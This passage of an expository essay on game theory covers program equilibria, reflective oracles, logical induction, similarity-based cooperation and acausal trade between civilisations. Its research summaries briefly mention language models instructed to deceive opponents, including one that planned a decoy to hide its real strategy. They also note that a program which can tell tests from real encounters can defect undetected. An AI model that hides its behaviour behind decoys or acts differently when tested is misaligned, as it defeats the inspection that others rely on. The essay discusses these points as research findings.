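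Deducting points for computation can also make cooperation easier. Suppose two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma a fixed number of times. Without a deduction, the best reply to tit for tat is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which earns 2 extra points in the version Halpern and Pass use. But counting the rounds takes memory, whereas tit for tat needs only the opponent's last move. If there are fifty rounds and each is worth 90 per cent as much as the one before, the extra points are worth only about 0.01 at the start. Tit for tat is an equilibrium if the deduction for the extra memory is larger than that.

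In the forests and diamonds example, however, penalising proof search can prevent cooperation. Suppose a player loses 0.1 points for running DupocBot, but there is no penalty for running CooperateBot or DefectBot. Two DupocBots get 1.9 each, but either player could switch to CooperateBot and get 2, since the other's DupocBot would still cooperate. The other player would then do best to switch to DefectBot and get 3. If these are the only programs and each player has to pick one, the only equilibrium is mutual defection.

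If the players can choose a program at random without losing points, there is also an equilibrium in which both choose DupocBot half the time, CooperateBot 40 per cent of the time and DefectBot 10 per cent. Each program then averages 1.8 points, and both players cooperate in 81 per cent of games. Against this mixture, and after losing 0.2 points for its use, PrudentBot would average 2.1 if it could prove that DupocBot defects against DefectBot, and 1.6 if it couldn't. PrudentBot would therefore upset the equilibrium only if it could find that proof within its computing limit.

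Deducting points for computation affects CliqueBot less. Two CliqueBots remain an equilibrium as long as the deduction for comparing texts is smaller than the one point a player would lose by switching. All these calculations follow Halpern and Pass in assuming that the players already know the deduction for each program and can pick the best one without any further deduction, whereas A and B would have to use computing power to work that out too.

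## Can uncertain beliefs avoid the paradoxes of self-reference?

No predictor that has to print C or D can predict Contrarian correctly, but one that prints a probability can. Suppose Contrarian cooperates with probability 1 − p whenever Seer prints p as the probability that Contrarian will cooperate. Seer is then correct if it prints 1/2, because p = 1/2 solves the equation p = 1 − p. Negation has no such fixed point when the only values are true and false.

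*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) begins with the game of matching pennies, where game theory avoids paradox in the same way. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the coins match, and the second wins it if they differ. If both were deterministic programs that could predict each other, no outcome would be consistent, because whoever was about to lose would switch. In the game's only Nash equilibrium, each player chooses heads with probability one half, so each can predict the other's odds perfectly without gaining an advantage.

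But probabilities alone are not enough. A harsher Contrarian could defect whenever Seer gives cooperation a probability of one half or more, and cooperate otherwise. Every prediction is then wrong, including one half. An agent's beliefs about itself raise the same problem. Formal languages like those in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* can express the sentence "I give this sentence a probability below one half". If the agent gives it less than one half and knows this, it knows the sentence is true and should give it probability 1. If the agent gives it one half or more and knows this, it should give it probability 0. Both contradictions arise only if someone knows whether a probability is exactly one half or very slightly less, so a consistent theory has to rule out that knowledge.

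### Reflective oracles

In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers a program's queries in a single step. A halting oracle, which determines whether ordinary programs stop, would not help the penny players, because it can't in general predict programs that consult it.

Fallenstein and colleagues define a *reflective* oracle, which answers questions about programs that may consult the same oracle. Given a program that prints 0 or 1 and a fraction p, the oracle must answer yes if the program prints 1 with probability greater than p, and no if the probability is less than p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer or choose between them at random.

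Suppose Contrarian asks this oracle whether Contrarian itself is more likely than not to cooperate, then does the opposite of what the answer suggests. If the oracle always answered yes, Contrarian would always defect and the answer would be wrong. Always answering no fails in the same way. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, Contrarian cooperates half the time, and the rules allow any answer when the probability is exactly one half. The harsher Contrarian can't exploit this freedom, because no question to the oracle reveals whether a probability equals one half.

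The oracle also has some freedom over programs that may never stop. Suppose a program prints 1 with probability 0.3, prints 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs for ever. The oracle must say yes for any p below 0.3 and no for any p above 0.5, but it can answer either way for values in between.

The argument that one oracle can satisfy these rules for all programs at once is easiest to see with Contrarian alone. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so that Contrarian cooperates with probability 1 − x. The rules require x to be 1 if x is below one half and 0 if x is above one half, and they allow any value at one half. A graph of the required value against the actual value therefore stays at 1 up to one half, drops vertically to 0, and stays there. The diagonal line on which the two values are equal must cross this graph, and it does so at one half. If the oracle couldn't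 randomise, the graph would have no vertical section, and the diagonal would pass through the gap without meeting it.

To prove that a reflective oracle exists for all programs together, Fallenstein and colleagues use an infinite table that lists the oracle's chance of saying yes to every question and every program's chance of printing 1. The rules determine which tables may follow any given table, and the proof looks for a table that may follow itself. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees one if three conditions hold: every table has a permitted successor, any mixture of two permitted successors is also permitted, and the rules still hold in the limit. The last two conditions hold because the oracle may give any answer at an exact tie. The proof does not show how to build the oracle.

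### From the oracle to Nash equilibrium

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions without simulating any agent. Let u₁ and u₀ be the payoffs it expects from action 1 and action 0, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent writes a program, E, that prints 1 with probability (1 + u₁ − u₀)/2, which is more than one half exactly when action 1 is better. It then asks the oracle whether E is more likely than not to print 1, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if it is no.

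E has to refer to the other players' programs, which refer to their own versions of E, which refer back to the first player. Kleene's theorem allows this circular reference. Each agent asks only one question, so none has to wait for another to finish.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the players' actions form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle's answers to these questions satisfy its rules. In matching pennies, each player is indifferent when the other plays heads with probability one half, so the oracle's random answers determine whether each chooses heads or tails. They also prove the converse, that every Nash equilibrium is produced by some reflective oracle. For the two drivers on the narrow road, one oracle sends both left and another sends both right.

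### The grain of truth problem

So far the players have known each other's programs. In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who have to learn how their opponents play. The players repeat a game forever and see every past move. Each begins with a probability for every strategy the others might be following, updates these probabilities as the game goes on, and plays a best reply to them. Suppose each player's beliefs contain a *grain of truth*, meaning that they give some positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others are actually following. Kalai and Lehrer proved that the players then learn to predict one another and eventually play very nearly as in a Nash equilibrium.

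The difficulty is finding a set of strategies that contains the best replies to beliefs about which of them an opponent is using. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give an example for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Every strategy in the set cooperates until some round t or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies it faces, its best reply is also in the set. But if we add tit for tat, the best reply falls outside the set. Adding that reply changes what the players should believe, which changes their best replies again. We also can't include every strategy, because there are too many for each to have a positive probability.

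Two results suggested that no large set would work. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, set out both:

- John Nachbar showed that, in games like matching pennies, no set of strategies can have four properties together. The players learn to predict each other. The set stays the same under simple changes, such as swapping the names of the actions. It always contains a nearly best reply. And for every random strategy in it, there is a deterministic one that only makes moves to which the random one gives at least some fixed probability.
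- Dean Foster and Peyton Young added a tiny random amount to each payoff in matching pennies. A player is then almost never exactly indifferent between heads and tails, so it doesn't randomise. An opponent who had learned to predict it would exploit it. The players therefore either fail to predict each other or fail to act on their predictions.

Leike and colleagues still found a large set. It contains every strategy that a program can follow using coin tosses and one particular reflective oracle, including all computable strategies. A program with the oracle can also average over the whole set and find a best reply to that average by asking the oracle about a program like E, so the set contains the best replies too.

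Wyeth and colleagues use a diagonal argument to show that this set lacks Nachbar's fourth property. In round t, one random strategy in the set queries the oracle about what program number t would probably do, then does the opposite. Every deterministic program has a number, so this strategy is certain to differ from each of them in some round. Foster and Young's argument fails because only payoffs that some program can produce are possible, which excludes most small random changes. In addition, the oracle's answers about programs that never stop are not fully fixed, and they can make the expected payoffs of two actions exactly equal.

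The 2016 paper's main convergence result is for players who don't know what game they are in. For these players, a grain of truth isn't enough to guarantee convergence to equilibrium. In one game of matching pennies, the first player repeats heads, heads, tails for ever and the second always plays heads. The second wins only a third of the time and could easily do better. But each player began with a strong belief that any departure from its routine would bring a payoff of zero for ever, and since neither departs, neither finds out that this is false. Leike and colleagues avoid this problem with Thompson sampling, in which a player picks one hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, acts on it for a while, and then picks again. Players who do this explore enough to converge on near-equilibrium play.

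Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom worked on the 2016 paper, say that it did not correctly state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, where the players know the game and don't experiment. They supply the proof. The result is striking because a player who maximises expected payoff never gains by randomising, yet in matching pennies such players end up choosing at random.

### What the oracle costs

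A reflective oracle is at best limit computable. Leike and colleagues construct one by a search. At stage k, a computer fills in the first k answers to a precision of 1/2ᵏ and checks them by running the programs concerned for k steps. If it finds that the answers can't be extended consistently, it goes back and changes earlier ones. Each answer eventually settles, but the computer can't determine when. The oracle can't be used to solve the halting problem because its random answers give too little information.

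All the players must also use the same oracle, meaning the same table of probabilities. They needn't share its random draws, because the oracle randomises independently each time someone asks. A and B could each run the search by Leike and colleagues, but its result depends on how they number the questions and which possibilities they try first. Drivers with different oracles might well crash. Wyeth and colleagues admit that it is hard to justify assuming a common oracle. They tentatively suggest that the assumption may suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind, but the forest-lovers and diamond-lovers are neither.

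### Does equilibrium play lead to trade?

In the game of forests and diamonds, A and B both defect, whichever reflective oracle they use. If B cooperates with probability q, A expects 2q points from cooperating and 1 + 2q from defecting. Dividing by 3 puts the payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, so defecting is better by 1/3, whatever q is. If action 1 is to cooperate, A's program E therefore prints 1 with probability (1 − 1/3)/2 = 1/3. This is below 1/2, so A defects, and the same reasoning applies to B.

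Repeated games have cooperative equilibria too, but A and B only choose once. So even a complete solution to the regress doesn't produce trade, because A would know exactly how likely B is to cooperate but still have no reason to cooperate in return.

This happens because A's question compares its two actions while holding B's behaviour fixed. Suppose instead that A and B each submit a version of Mirror that asks the oracle whether the other program is more likely than not to cooperate, and cooperates if the answer is yes. Neither program loops, but three outcomes are consistent with the oracle's rules: both cooperate, both defect, or each cooperates with probability one half. Löb's theorem ruled out mutual defection for two FairBots, but here the outcome depends on the oracle, which A and B cannot choose.

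Agents who ask the original question can also cooperate if they choose programs instead of actions, as two CliqueBots do. The proof-searching programs in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) can likewise do better than the Nash equilibrium of the original dilemma, because they play a different game in which each side can read the other's code.

### Agents that predict themselves

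*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) changes how the agent evaluates its actions without changing the game. The agent has beliefs about whole universes that include itself, not just about its surroundings as an ordinary learning agent does, so it predicts its own actions along with everyone else's. It treats each action it considers as evidence about which universe it is in, and therefore about what similar agents are doing, without needing to see their code. This is evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news to learn you had taken.

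In the game of forests and diamonds, let a be the probability A assigns to B cooperating if A cooperates, and b the probability if A defects. Cooperating is better news when 2a > 1 + 2b, or equivalently when a exceeds b by more than one half. For a causal reasoner a and b are equal, so cooperating is never better news.

Meulemans and colleagues work through an example with the same payoffs. Each agent assigns probability α to the other being an exact copy of itself, and otherwise treats the other as an independent draw from a large set of strategies. The gap between a and b then equals the agent's current probability that it faces a copy, so the agent cooperates once that probability exceeds one half.

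Suppose that α starts at 10 per cent and that two players who really are copies play repeatedly, each caring only about the current round. At first they both defect. Joint defection is more likely if they are copies, because only one strategy has to produce it rather than two. If a randomly drawn strategy has one chance in two of defecting in each of the early rounds, every round of joint defection doubles the odds that they are copies. α reaches 47 per cent after three rounds and 64 per cent after four, so they cooperate from the fifth round on. If α starts too low, and enough strategies in the set always defect, they go on defecting for ever.

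A and B have no earlier rounds to learn from, so in this example they would need to start with α above one half. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a high α on grounds of simplicity, because a universe with two identical agents takes roughly half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. That is a reason to give weight to the possibility of meeting a copy, but A and B are not exact copies because they want different things.

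The evidence these agents can collect is also limited. Two agents who always cooperate never see what the other would do if they defected, so nothing contradicts their belief that the other would defect too. Agents who believe their choices are independent, and always defect, also never see evidence against their belief. The false beliefs of the penny players survived in the same way. The case for cooperating therefore rests on the beliefs the agents start with, and experience may never correct them.

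To show that such agents can have a grain of truth, Meulemans and colleagues prove that a predictor they call the Reflective Universal Inductor exists. It is an alternative to reflective oracles and can reason consistently about universes containing agents that use the same predictor. Its beliefs cover all computable universes and favour simpler ones.

### Beliefs about unproved mathematics

A computable alternative is to let A be unsure about mathematics. If A has the text of B's program, then what the program does is a mathematical fact. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) points out that standard probability theory does not allow doubt about such facts, because anyone whose beliefs obey its rules must give every logical truth probability 1, even if nobody has proved it yet.

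Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a solution in *Logical Induction* (2016). The paper treats each statement as a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and the share's price as the statement's probability. If the prices of "B's program cooperates" and "B's program doesn't cooperate" added up to 90 cents, a trader could buy both and be sure of gaining 10 cents. A logical inductor sets prices so that, roughly, no trading strategy that runs reasonably fast and limits its possible losses can make unlimited profits over time. The paper gives an algorithm that does this. It assigns probabilities to unproved conjectures, the results of long computations and statements about its own probabilities, and these probabilities often reflect a pattern well before anyone could check the individual cases.

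The trading rule also deals with self-reference. For example, traders could bet on a series of sentences, one for each day, of the form "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents". If the prices stayed well below 50 cents, the sentences would be true and traders could keep profiting by buying them. If they stayed well above, traders could keep profiting by selling. So the prices have to approach 50 cents, much as the oracle had to give Contrarian one half.

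A computer could run a logical inductor, but not a reflective oracle. However, the rule only forbids unlimited profits, so the inductor can be badly wrong in any finite number of cases, including the single decision A has to make.

Other researchers have tried to extend the proofs of cooperation to agents who are confident but not certain. Suppose "believes" means "gives a probability of at least 90 per cent". An agent can then believe p, and believe that p implies q, while giving q a probability of only 80 per cent. The joining rule therefore fails, and so does the usual proof of Löb's theorem, which relies on it. Payor's lemma is more promising because its proof never combines two uncertain beliefs. It requires only that theorems have probability 1, and that if p provably implies q, then q is at least as probable as p.

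Demski's *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* proves a version of Payor's Lemma with belief in place of proof. It shows that if a group provably cooperates whenever its members believe it to be trustworthy, then it cooperates. The condition resembles common p-belief, but it comes from shared reasoning and needs no public event.

It is still unclear how solid this result is. Demski had not confirmed that the assumptions were reasonable, or checked that an agent could hold them consistently while reasoning about its own probabilities. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* derives a similar result within an existing logic designed to let an agent assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Its author later added a note calling the post's framing "somewhat confused", but stood by some of the core intuitions. LessWrong's entry on *Payor's Lemma*, last edited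 in May 2026, still presents the probabilistic version as a hope.

Even if the lemma holds, it relaxes only one requirement. The members can be 90 per cent sure, rather than certain, that everyone will cooperate, but the link from their beliefs to their actions still has to be a theorem. In a program game, that theorem comes from reading everyone's code.

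## What changes when the partners cannot see each other's code?

The forest-lovers and the diamond-lovers have no code to read, and perhaps no direct evidence of each other's existence. Before making any diamonds, A has to infer that B exists, that B wants diamonds, and that B's decision to grow forests depends on how A decides. A might learn something about B's existence and values from astronomy and biology. The dependence is harder to infer, because FairBot and similar programs establish it by examining the partner's program, which A cannot do.

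### Programs that see part of each other

Duclaux and colleagues, whose Lean proofs about fully visible programs came up earlier, also studied programs with limited information about their opponents. In this version of the program game, each program receives a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's text. The belief gives a probability to each program the opponent might be. A fixed rule, called a transparency map, determines which belief each program leads to. If every program leads to a belief that identifies it with certainty, the game is an ordinary program game. If all programs lead to the same belief, the players learn nothing about each other, and choosing a program amounts to choosing a move.

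DupocBot's counterpart in this game is TauDupocBot. For each program its opponent might be, it looks for a proof that the program would cooperate with it, then adds up the probabilities of the programs that pass. It cooperates if the total reaches a threshold called its caution. Suppose its caution is 0.8, and it assigns 85 per cent probability to programs that provably cooperate and 15 per cent to DefectBot. It then cooperates, so it gets nothing if the opponent is in fact DefectBot, whereas DupocBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects.

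The main theorem concerns undetectable deviations. A player has these if, whatever program they submit and whatever belief it receives, they could replace it with one that makes any move they like and looks exactly the same to the opponent. When both players have undetectable deviations, the only outcomes of program equilibria are the Nash equilibria of the original game. (The theorem leaves out equilibria in which players pick their programs at random.)

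To prove this, suppose A and B submit programs that cooperate with each other. A could swap its program for an indistinguishable one that defects. B's program would receive the same belief as before and still cooperate, so A would get 3 instead of 2. The original pair was therefore not an equilibrium. The same argument rules out every outcome in which somebody cooperates, which leaves only mutual defection.

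Knowing a great deal about a partner may not help. A could learn B's history, its programming language and the first million lines of its code, and B could still defect undetected if a later line decides whether it cooperates. A needs an observation that would have been different if B were going to defect. Tests have the same weakness, because B can change its program's behaviour in all the untested cases without A noticing. Tests therefore deter defection only if B's program can't tell a test from the real encounter.

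Duclaux and colleagues tested how much transparency is enough by simulating populations of eight programs playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. Defecting always gained a player 1 point, as in the game of forests and diamonds, but a partner's cooperation was worth 3 points instead of 2. They measured transparency as the fraction by which a program's belief reduces the uncertainty about its opponent's identity, and raised it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01.

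Cooperation appeared suddenly. In one set of simulations, programs that behaved alike were harder to tell apart. With caution at 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium existed, and every simulated population reached it. With caution at 0.5 the threshold was only 0.14, and it was 0.07 when programs with similar texts were the ones that were hard to tell apart. Programs that insisted on certainty needed full transparency. Below the threshold, populations ended in mutual defection, apart from a few narrow ranges in which they cycled without settling. (These results assume that proofs of a failed search don't fit within the programs' budgets. If they do fit, cooperation still appears at high transparency, but without a single threshold.)

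The low thresholds are encouraging but depend on the players knowing that the opponent is one of eight programs. A's list of possible partners is endless, so removing 14 per cent of A's uncertainty about B might still leave more candidates than A could ever examine.

### Agents that read code without proving anything

People usually predict what a program will do by reading it, without proving anything about it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can play program games in this way. They first showed models 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent who always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, predicted 88.0 per cent correctly after the researchers removed the comments and revealing class names, and 84.2 per cent when random strings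 replaced nearly every name in the code. Models did worse on strategies that make random choices.

Copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play each other in ten successive matches. Before every match but the first, they could read their opponent's previous program. Some had instructions to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively, and some to deceive when that would help them. The deceivers did not do much better than their opponents. One planned to use a decoy that resembled a simple greedy rule to hide a routine that looked one move ahead, but it left the decoy out of the program it wrote. The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards, because the models had begun to respond to how their opponents had played.

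In a further experiment, pairs of agents built on DeepSeek-V3 wrote programs meant to cooperate with *similar* programs, a looser version of CliqueBot. The agents in each pair didn't coordinate. Over ten games of twenty rounds, they cooperated in 85.5 per cent of moves, and in 305 of the 306 cases that followed a round of joint cooperation. It is hard to tell how much of this came from recognising similarity, because the instructions also suggested cooperating at first and falling back on tit for tat, which would produce much the same figures in a repeated game.

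Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, likewise use a language model to interpret the opponent's code approximately. Their system repeatedly rewrites a program in response to the opponent's, guided by the program's score and by tests of whether it runs. They offer this as a practical substitute for formal proof, since Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that works on every program.

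These agents can do without proofs, but they still need a text to read. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner list perfect transparency among their study's limitations.

### Does the theorem rule out acausal trade?

The theorem about undetectable deviations seems to be a bigger problem for A and B than for any of these programs. If B decides to keep its resources for diamonds, A will never receive any evidence of the decision.

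Whether this makes the deviation undetectable depends on how A learned about B. If A had enough computing power to work out B's entire history from the laws of physics, A would find B's decision to defect in that history. In this sense, transparency doesn't require a signal. But A would have to know which laws and starting conditions to use, and calculate accurately enough to catch a single decision. If A has only general knowledge, such as what evolution tends to produce and what intelligent species tend to value, B can defect without changing anything A knows, and the theorem applies in full.

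Another way to avoid the proof's conclusion doesn't require A to know any more about B. The proof compares A's options while holding B's program fixed, which is correct for a causal reasoner, but an evidential reasoner would object. If B's leaders think much as A's do, A's decision to swap its program is evidence that B's leaders are deciding to swap theirs. A would then expect to end up with 1, not 3.

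Cooperation only works with a partner who will reciprocate, so *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) calls it foolish to cooperate with a causal reasoner, who won't. The paper also describes imaginary mystical brands that make their bearers cooperate with one another. Bearers of one brand needn't cooperate with bearers of another, even if the brands are otherwise identical. A causal reasoner would see no reason to accept a brand, but a common ancestor of all the agents would want them to take every brand available. The paper suggests that agents who can bind themselves in advance could get the same result without brands.

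### How much correlation is enough?

An evidential reasoner who is sure that B exists should cooperate if B's probability of cooperating is higher by more than one half when A cooperates than when A defects, as we saw with agents that predict themselves. A also has to allow for the possibility that B doesn't exist. Let e be the probability that it does, and let p and q be its probabilities of cooperating, if it exists, given that A cooperates or defects. A then expects 2ep from cooperating and 1 + 2eq from defecting, so cooperating is better when

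e(p − q) > 1/2.

Suppose A is 90 per cent sure that B exists, and thinks B will cooperate with probability 0.8 if A does and 0.1 if A doesn't. Then e(p − q) is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and A should cooperate because it expects 1.44 from cooperating and 1.18 from defecting.

Now suppose A is equally sure B exists but thinks B is generous by nature, with p = 0.9 and q = 0.6. A has more reason than before to expect forests, but e(p − q) is only 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. A expects 1.62 from cooperating and 2.08 from defecting, so it should defect. B's goodwill is no reason for A to cooperate, because the case for cooperating depends only on how much A's choice changes the estimate.

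If A thinks the probability that B exists is 1/2 or less, the condition can't hold even for a perfect copy, because p − q is never more than 1. The threshold is this high because B's cooperation is worth only two forests to A. If it were worth a hundred, e(p − q) would only have to exceed 1/100. Stein-Perlman's claim that specialising could bring astronomically large gains is therefore important, because large enough gains would satisfy the condition even if the correlation were weak and B probably didn't exist.

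Estimating p and q is harder than applying the formula. A can't look up how often civilisations like B cooperated when civilisations like A did, so it has to judge how similar B's reasoning is to its own when it can observe only its own.

### Similarity that agents can measure

When agents can measure their similarity, even a causal reasoner may cooperate. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld et al., 2022) describes one such arrangement. Two players each submit a policy, and each policy receives a single number that indicates how different the two policies are. In the paper's simplest example, a policy is just a threshold, and it cooperates if the number is no higher than that threshold. The number is the distance between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1.

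If both players choose a threshold of 1, the thresholds don't differ and the error is never more than 1, so both always cooperate. Suppose A lowers its threshold to 0.9 so that it sometimes defects. The thresholds now differ by 0.1. A cooperates when 0.1 plus the error is at most 0.9, which happens 80 per cent of the time. B cooperates when 0.1 plus the error is at most 1, which happens 90 per cent of the time. With the payoffs for forests and diamonds, A gains 0.2 by defecting more often and loses 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 because B also defects more often, so A breaks even. If B's cooperation were worth 3 points to A instead of 2, A would lose by the change.

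With a suitable measure of difference, one number can support every outcome that full access to source code can, provided each player gets more than the other could force them down to. If the number carries no information, only the Nash equilibria of the original game remain. The paper suggests that a mediator could supply the number, or that agents might see that their policies come from the same code base. A and B have neither, and their case for cooperating rests on a belief about similarity that would not change even if B changed its policy.

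*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) builds such a belief into the definition of equilibrium. Each player assigns a probability b to the other making the same switch if they change strategy. Two players using the same strategy are in a similarity equilibrium if neither expects to gain by switching, given b. The definition gives Nash equilibrium when b is 0. When b is 1, the players are exact copies and must choose whatever is best for both, as Hofstadter wanted.

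In the game of forests and diamonds, a player who abandons mutual cooperation gets 1 with probability b and 3 otherwise. The average is 3 − 2b, which is less than the 2 from mutual cooperation if b is above one half. A player who abandons mutual defection gets 2b on average, which is more than the 1 from mutual defection if b is above one half. The only similarity equilibrium is therefore mutual cooperation when b is above one half and mutual defection when b is below it. This is the earlier condition with e equal to 1 and b in place of p − q.

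Kundu and colleagues also tested how language models respond when told how similar they are to the other player. They gave nine models a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and a similarity score from 0 to 100 per cent, ten times at each score. Six models always defected at 0 per cent, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent, and always cooperated at 100 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, often reasoning that it had no control over a separate decision-maker. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at a score of 80 per cent, where it did so in 70 per cent of its decisions, and never cooperated at higher scores. The older GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection throughout.

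The models' written reasoning mostly concerned their own payoffs and seldom mentioned the total benefit to both players. References to superrationality became more common as the score rose. So at least some artificial agents act on the argument from correlation for selfish reasons, which nearly all of Hofstadter's correspondents declined to do.

The models may not have been right to do so. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also responded to similarity scores that were random noise, and some models cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. When models judged similarity by reading another model's reasoning, they consistently rated it as very similar to their own. If A has the same tendency, it will overestimate p − q and give away its forests for nothing.

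### Cooperation across a large universe

Oesterheld's 2017 proposal, now known as evidential cooperation in large worlds, applies the argument from correlation to all the civilisations that reason as we do, instead of to a single partner. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) explains that gains could arise because pursuing one goal in one place may bring diminishing returns, so that the thousandth forest adds less than the first. Civilisations with different goals could then all gain if each pursued a mixture of everyone's goals. Functional decision theory, a relative of the updateless theory, and some variants of causal decision theory also take this kind of correlation into account.

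Under this scheme, A needs to estimate what civilisations that reason like it tend to want. It doesn't have to simulate B or know that B in particular exists. But the correlation has to hold between agents with different values. A makes diamonds and B grows forests, so their actions have nothing in common unless both civilisations think they are answering the same question, something like "Should I help those who reason as I do and want something else?"

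Having many partners also makes the result more predictable. With one partner and p = 0.8, A has a one-in-five chance of getting nothing in return. If a million partners each cooperate with probability 0.8, independently of one another given A's choice, the share that cooperates will be very close to 80 per cent. A comment in *ECL potential objections and FAQ* makes this point, citing the law of large numbers, and concludes that it limits how much risk aversion should matter in practice. It adds the caveat that correlated agents tend to be biased in the same direction. If A has misjudged how far reasoning is correlated, a million similar civilisations have probably made the same mistake, and having many partners does not protect A against it.

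More partners don't necessarily bring a larger return. If a million civilisations reason like A but want a million different things, each has to divide its favours a million ways. Together they then give A about as much as one partner would if it gave A all its favours. Extra partners are a clear gain only if civilisations far outnumber goals, or if one favour can satisfy several goals at once.

### Norms and contracts in place of partners

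Critch also thinks that one-to-one deals are the wrong model. In *Acausal normalcy*, he argues that a civilisation would do better to work out what distant civilisations generally value and provide it, so that many reward it at once. He describes an acausal society, in which civilisations also settle on norms, including which trades to refuse. Each could discover these norms by reasoning about what beings like itself would endorse on reflection, and he thinks moral philosophers have been doing roughly this for centuries. His main candidate is respect for boundaries, which would require, for example, getting someone's consent before entering their home, or humanity's consent before visiting Earth.

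Critch compares this kind of reflection to Payor's lemma. A civilisation considers whether others who consider the norm would support it, and if they would, it supports the norm too. This sounds circular, but so does the lemma's premise. A reader asked whether the proposal was the same idea as evidential cooperation in large worlds, since neither requires simulations.

I think the comparison leaves out the hardest step, proving the lemma's premise without any code to read. Critch himself expects many agents, including AI systems, won't discover or obey such norms on their own.

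It is also uncertain what the norms would be. Wei Dai, whose work on updateless decision theory underlies much of this subject, asked why Critch expected a set of norms at all, when civilisations might instead work out their ultimate values and merge them into a single goal. Critch replied that merging needs protective rules of its own, since a partner could exaggerate its preferences to get a larger share. Another reader pointed out that most civilisations might, for reasons unknown to us, detest logarithmic spirals, in which case we would be breaking a norm against them without realising it.

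A related idea is to agree on a contract simple enough for everyone to find, in the form of a small program that controls some part of each civilisation's behaviour. A program's output doesn't depend on who runs it or why, just as 23 + 17 is 40 for everybody. Civilisation A therefore wouldn't need to understand B's politics, psychology or technology. It would only need to know what the contract recommends and how many civilisations follow it. The contract could itself take the number of followers into account, for example by requiring nothing unless enough others are likely to take part.

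This makes B's behaviour much easier to predict, provided that B follows the contract. Sceptics ask how A could know that a complicated civilisation hasn't rejected the contract and let A waste its resources. Defenders answer that A should reason about the whole class of civilisations that might adopt the contract, not about any particular partner. But B can still decline to follow it without A finding out, so a causal reasoner would decline, and an evidential reasoner must still estimate e, p and q. The contract's real advantage is that a simple question with an obvious answer may produce a higher correlation than a complicated one.

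### Too many possible partners

Both sides of these arguments accept that A can't examine every possible partner individually. In *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*, a discussion of whether traders might be simulating our world, one participant points out that there are too many civilisations to simulate, so traders could only take a sample and act on its statistics. That would tempt each civilisation to free-ride, benefiting from what others provide without providing anything itself. If enough did, trade might collapse.

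The reply in the same discussion is that more civilisations also means more simulators. If each civilisation simulates a million others, about a million others simulate it. A civilisation could then choose to help only those that, in its simulations, help the civilisations they simulate.

A small example supports the reply. Suppose there are a thousand forest-lovers and a thousand diamond-lovers, and each simulates a hundred civilisations of the other kind, chosen at random. Each cooperates with a probability equal to the share of its sample that cooperates. A forest-lover appears in about a hundred samples. By cooperating, it raises the cooperating share of each by one hundredth, so each of those hundred diamond-lovers grows 0.02 more forests on average. That makes two extra forests in all, as many as it would get from a single partner who copied its move, so sampling doesn't weaken the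 incentive in this case. But the simulations have to be good enough to reveal free-riding, which is impossible if deviations are undetectable. The chain of simulations also has to stop somewhere, as it does for the ε-grounded program, and the person who offered the reply wasn't sure that civilisations could reach this equilibrium.

Nobody knows how many partners there are or what proportion of them trade. One reader in *Help me understand how do multiverse acausal trades work* raises this objection for a finite universe, and adds that in an infinite one we don't even know how to weigh one kind of civilisation against another. Another reader calls these "baby problems for baby animals", because an advanced civilisation could survey the technological species within its reach and extrapolate, or simulate how species typically develop. It also wouldn't have to simulate anyone at full size if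 a civilisation's values stop changing once its technology matures.

Surveys might well give A a reasonable value for e, but they would provide much less information about p − q, because surveying the species that A can reach shows how often they cooperate, not how their choices vary with A's. Critics on LessWrong add that, of the vast range of possible civilisations, only a minute fraction would care about any particular favour, and some would prefer that nobody did it. This resembles the objection to Pascal's wager that there are many possible gods, who would reward and punish different things.

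Stuart Armstrong, who wrote about the two copies in different universes, concluded that most obstacles to acausal trade are practical rather than theoretical. One obstacle, which he calls a "double decrease", makes the others worse. If some civilisations drop out, those that remain receive less, so they have less reason to contribute and cut back too. The effect also works in reverse, so a large network encourages its members to give more. Armstrong allows that there could be so many possible traders that a good deal of trade happens anyway.

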